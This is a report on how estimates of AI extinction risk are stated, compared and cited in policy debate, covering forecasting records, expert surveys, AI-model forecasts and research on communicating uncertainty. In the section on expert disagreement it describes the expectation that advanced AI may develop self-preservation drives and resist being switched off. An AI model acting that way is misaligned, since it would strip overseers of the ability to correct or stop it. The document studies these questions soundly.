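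The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes how people might lose control of AI systems and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. It doesn't give an overall probability of extinction. This is reasonable for a document that needs broad agreement, and it avoids presenting an average as a consensus. But a minister reading it can't tell whether experts' estimates range from 1% to 5% or from 0.01% to 50%. The report also omits Bengio's own estimate, which in 2023 was about 20% for a catastrophic outcome.

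In September 2026 the estimates became much more prominent. Hinton briefed US senators, and Darren Jones cited Hubinger in his letter calling for an AI treaty. Neither event shows that the estimates changed anyone's mind. Jones may already have wanted a treaty and cited Hubinger because the warning supported it, and the senators had invited a speaker whose views were well known.

Showing that an estimate influenced a decision would take a different kind of record. A legislator might tell a committee that the figure had changed their vote, or successive drafts of a bill might show a new safety requirement that its sponsors justified with the number. Even then, the number might not be the real reason, because politicians often give reasons they think will persuade others, and a percentage from a lab employee is convenient for that. An experiment would give clearer evidence. Researchers could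 send legislative staff briefings that differed only in whether they put the risk at 1% or 10%, and ask them to draft advice for their employer. The advice would show whether the number affected their recommendations, and whether they included the event, the deadline and the source when they passed the estimate on.

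## Which ways of stating the risk are accurate, and which mislead?

A statement of extinction risk can be accurate in two ways. It is faithful if its audience learns what the source believes, including the event, the deadline and any conditions. It is reliable if the number is a good guide to what will happen. "Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 above 10%" is faithful to his post, even if the real danger is tiny.

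Critics and supporters of these numbers often confuse whether an estimate is reliable with whether it is reported accurately. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) questions the reliability of p(doom), calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". That complaint may be right, but soon after quoting Hubinger's "within the next decade", the article gets his timeframe wrong, restating his estimate as a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Rereading the post is enough to correct this error, whereas people have argued for years about whether anyone can make such a number reliable.

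### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways a forecaster might persuade a skeptic. One is to count past cases, but AI has never caused human extinction, and the extinction of animal species is no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

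A forecaster could also reason from a theory, but nobody has a theory of AI equivalent to the one scientists use to estimate the risk from asteroids. Those scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which lets them work out how often large ones should occur, and they can calculate how much dust would darken the sky.

That leaves personal judgment, which skeptics might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show how well someone forecasts very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a number below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one was 95% likely to score better under the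 logarithmic rule, a common way to grade forecasts.

This overstates the difficulty, because their two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the outcomes hides the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, somewhat over 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Researchers could run a test of that size, but it would measure skill at judging rare events in general. A forecaster who is good at estimating deaths from lightning may have no special insight into AI.

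Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic scoring rule also infinitely penalizes anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose a higher number. The penalty argument is weaker than it looks, because a high number can honestly reflect uncertainty. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should bet as if it were about 5%.

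Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument doesn't depend on this mathematics. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom. If it bans companies from releasing the weights of their AI models, the companies and their users lose out, and a forecaster's belief that the risk is 10% is not an adequate explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

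Hinton, who has called such numbers a wild guess, told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, agrees and adds that even a correct number might not help. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been right, but they hadn't seriously considered whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a minister who knew that the risk of extinction was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry about engineered viruses, military systems or something else.

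### Policy already rests on guesses

AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology or regulate it is a bet on how large the benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes down the odds. Without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever decides. AI Impacts treats its survey results as rough estimates that call for urgent further analysis, and as proof that many people in the field are worried.

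Numbers also show how much people disagree, which words such as "serious" and "remote" can hide. Advisers who say 10% and 0.1% clearly disagree, and can look for the step in the argument where their views diverge. To make such disagreements more productive, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose asking experts for early warning signs that researchers can check within a few years. They also recommend rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers, as the XPT later did, because this gives feedback in days instead of decades.

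That method can't expose a mistake that everyone shares. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters in a future tournament could start from the medians published after the last one. But Karger and colleagues agree with them that a bare number isn't enough, writing that numerical probabilities alone "win few hearts and minds" and that people want explanations. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities let the public see who is consistently right about AI progress. That holds for progress because people can observe it, but it doesn't hold for extinction.

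Much of the disagreement is about what a policy costs. A law that costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L* is worth having when the risk is greater than *C*/(*rL*). If the law removes a tenth of the risk, and extinction is 10,000 times as bad as the law's cost, the threshold is 0.1%. If the law costs a hundred times as much, the threshold rises to 10%.

In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. All of those estimates justify the cheap law, but they don't settle whether to pass the expensive one. The superforecasters might not agree on the cheap law, since a quarter of them gave estimates close to zero. These forecasts are therefore a reasonable basis for inexpensive precautions, such as incident reporting, but a weak one for halting AI development. Anyone who considers extinction infinitely bad will reject this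 reasoning, because on that view any chance above zero justifies any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that view to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

One reader of their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claims that restricting AI is unnecessary or would increase the danger. Another noted that a p(doom) doesn't include *r*, which is how much a law would change the risk. Governments need to know this, and hardly any well-known estimate includes it.

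### Have the forecasters been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both main groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results AI later achieved on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

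| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results reflect faster general progress in AI, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Counted as one surprise, the results favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because AI could advance quickly and remain under control. The results therefore don't establish that the experts are also right about extinction, which they rated about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

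The experts also made larger errors on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the record so far doesn't show whose extinction estimate to trust.

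Individual participants clearly outperformed the educated public but did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. If applied to extinction, it would always predict survival, and it would be right every time until an extinction occurred.

The participants' median was much more accurate than a typical individual's estimate, by about one standard deviation. That is a reason for reporters to prefer a group's median to one famous person's estimate, though not a strong one, because averaging removes individual errors but leaves any bias the whole group shares.

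### Why experts stay so far apart

Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that they disagree about whether advanced AI will be a tool or something closer to an agent. Those who see it as a tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The rest tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

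Before reading anything, 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements and can't be classed simply as worried or unworried. A reporter could accurately cite either percentage alone, but readers would get opposite impressions of the field depending on which one was cited.

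Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Of the experts who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But that 15% is only about four of the roughly 25 people who knew the term well. Familiarity with another safety concept explained only about 5% of the variation in whether experts considered the risks overstated. Skepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship program in AI safety.

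If Field is right about the two views, an estimate is much more useful when it comes with a reason. A skeptic who hears "Above 10%, because I expect these systems to resist being switched off" can dispute that expectation.

### From a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity

Forecasting smaller disasters as well as the largest ones makes estimates easier to check. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale every week (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The questions range from losses of about a thousand lives, or equivalent damage, to a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

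*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the models' median forecasts on September 10 for an AI-caused catastrophe of that size. It compares them with human experts' answers to a similar question that spring.

| By the end of | Four AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

All of these figures include disasters that most people would survive, so the corresponding chances of extinction must be lower still.

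AIRO differs because it also covers smaller losses. In a few years, anyone will be able to check how often AI incidents killed a thousand people or did comparable damage. If the models' estimates prove far too high or too low, readers can discount the same models' forecasts of larger disasters.

Accurate predictions of small losses would show that the models work for ordinary AI accidents, but the largest risks could still come from causes that never produce small losses. Small asteroids are a guide to large ones because both follow the same physics, whereas a fraud carried out with a chatbot and a takeover by a superintelligent system may have almost nothing in common.

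Another reason for caution is that the four models' estimates for 2050 varied fivefold, from 1.5% to 7.5%. The estimates also aren't independent of human opinion, because the models had access to the web, where Hubinger's estimate had been spreading for two days. The institute argues for trusting them partly because an AI model matched superforecasters in a July 2026 test. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the test left out the discussion and updating that make superforecasters accurate. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is reasonable.

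The forecasts change, so anyone who cites one should say when it was made. Harford put the 2050 figure at less than 5%, although it had been 6% at the launch. Readers of his column can't tell whether a later run of the models explains the difference.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Most tests of what happens when communicators admit uncertainty have used official statistics and health information. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website. The researchers added numerical ranges or verbal caveats to short news texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Ranges reduced trust only slightly. People's existing opinions affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

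In two later studies with over 10,000 participants, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that a vague statement that a figure was uncertain consistently reduced trust in the information, and did so more than a range. It reduced trust in the source in only one of the two studies. The researchers advise against replacing a known range with a sentence such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

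Readers react differently to a risk stated as a range, and averages hide those differences. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies of environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, studies of ranges and caveats have often found no effect on trust.

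If these results carry over to AI, a speaker who says "5% to 20%" should lose less trust than one who says "about 10%, but it's very uncertain". It is doubtful that they do, because a statistician can calculate the range around an unemployment rate from measurements, while the range around an extinction estimate is itself a guess about how accurate the estimate is. Hinton's "wild guess" is the kind of caveat that lowers trust in a number, and in this case it probably should. A communicator who removes it to seem more credible gains trust that the estimate doesn't justify.

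Admitting uncertainty early may also protect trust if a claim later proves wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes research in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had told them. Their trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less if the original message had mentioned uncertainty.

### Six statements compared

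The table judges six ways of stating the risk by fidelity alone. A high rating doesn't mean that the number is right.

| Statement | Fidelity | What the audience can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| "My p(doom) is 25%." | low | the event and the deadline |
| "In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." | high | how widely the answers varied |
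| "Experts say AI could wipe out humanity." | low | which experts, how likely and by when |
| "Hubinger sees a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone by 2036." | fairly high | that he said *more than* 10% |
| "Building AI is like playing Russian roulette." | low | the speaker's actual estimate |
| "The median expert gives a 1% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid." | high | how widely the answers varied |

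A p(doom) stated without a defined outcome or deadline can mislead even experts. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in its announcement of AIRO that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios had reported his 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", with no deadline. If forecasting specialists fill in the missing details incorrectly, other readers will too.

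A writer who begins with "experts say" can choose experts whose estimates support either an alarmed or a relaxed view. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years. The experts in the comparison with AIRO gave the same 5% chance to a much less severe event, the death of a tenth of humanity, by 2100.

Adding "more than" is enough to make the 1-in-X version accurate, although the format may make the risk seem slightly larger. The Russian roulette comparison is harder to correct because its odds are always 1 in 6, whatever the speaker believes the risk to be.

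The last statement comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June. The statement gives the event, the deadline and the condition, so a reader who expects rapid progress knows which number to use. Shortening it to "experts put the risk at 1% to 5%" would mislead readers, who would take the range as the spread of expert opinion rather than the difference between two scenarios. A range is accurate only if the writer says what varies, because ranges in this debate can mean several things. Hinton's 10% to 20% describes one man's imprecise judgment, AIRO's 1.5% to 7.5% describes disagreement among AI models, and the XPT's 0.25% to 12% covers the middle half of a group of experts.

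If the risk is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slower progress, a law to slow AI wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths. The law might not work, and the two scenarios may differ in ways other than speed.

### Rewriting a claim about Hubinger

The following sentence is typical of the short versions that circulated in September 2026. It repeats Chen and Shendruk's deadline error and does not name the speaker.

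| Version | Words | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 is 10%. | 10 | |
| The chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 is 10%. | 10 | correct deadline |
| The chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 is above 10%. | 11 | "above" restored |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 above 10%. | 19 | speaker added |
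| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally thinks the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 is above 10%. | 21 | basis added |
| The same, followed by: In a mid-2026 panel, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050. | 42 | comparison added |

Nobody has measured how forceful each version is, but some of the effects are easy to predict. Moving the deadline to 2036 makes the danger seem less immediate, and "above" makes it seem larger. Naming Hubinger weakens the claim by presenting it as one man's opinion instead of a fact, although his job gives the opinion some authority. "Personally thinks" weakens it slightly further.

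The comparison probably weakens the statement more than any other addition, and it doubles the length. The writer includes it for reliability, because readers who see only one estimate can't know that other informed people give much lower ones. An accurate report of Hubinger's view doesn't require it, since he didn't mention the panel. The choice of comparison strongly affects how readers see Hubinger. Next to the panel he looks like an outlier, but he would seem to speak for the field if the writer had instead added that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable". A survey is usually the fairer choice, because the writer can't pick an individual who happens to agree or disagree.

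A headline has room for only the most important parts of a 42-word statement. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no deadline. It also combines "chance" with "could", so a reader might think Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance that AI will be *capable* of killing everyone. "Anthropic researcher puts chance AI kills everyone by 2036 above 10%" fixes both problems and is one word shorter. The basis for the estimate and the comparison can go in the opening paragraph.

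### Could accurate wording understate the urgency?

Someone who expects a catastrophe might object that stating the risk this carefully is dangerous. The 42-word version ends on 2%, and a busy reader may remember that number and feel relieved. People also tend to take qualifications as a sign that the speaker isn't very worried. If the danger is real, an accurate statement that leads nobody to act has failed in what matters most.

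The objection is right about wording that is only technically correct, such as "very unlikely" for a 10% risk. Wording that predictably gives people the wrong idea is unfaithful even if it follows the rules, because fidelity depends on what the audience learns.

Speakers don't need to exaggerate to convey urgency, because urgency depends on more than the probability. They can state the other factors separately: "I think the chance is above 10%, that is far too high to accept, and we don't yet have a plan." A researcher who believes all three but reports only the percentage leaves out much of what they think.

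Exaggeration also damages researchers' credibility later. Even if the chance of extinction by 2036 were exactly 10%, there would be a 90% chance that people would survive and could remember the warning. Those who heard "by 2030" will decide in 2030 that the researchers were wrong, six years before Hubinger's own deadline. The vaccine research suggests that they would be more forgiving if the original warning had included its uncertainty.

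A more accurate warning can also be more alarming. The CBS headline, for example, would be both if it included a ten-year deadline and said "kills" instead of "could kill". A campaigner or press officer who is unsure how people will understand a sentence can test it on a few dozen people outside the field, then ask them what might happen, by when, how likely the speaker thinks it is and how worried the speaker seems.
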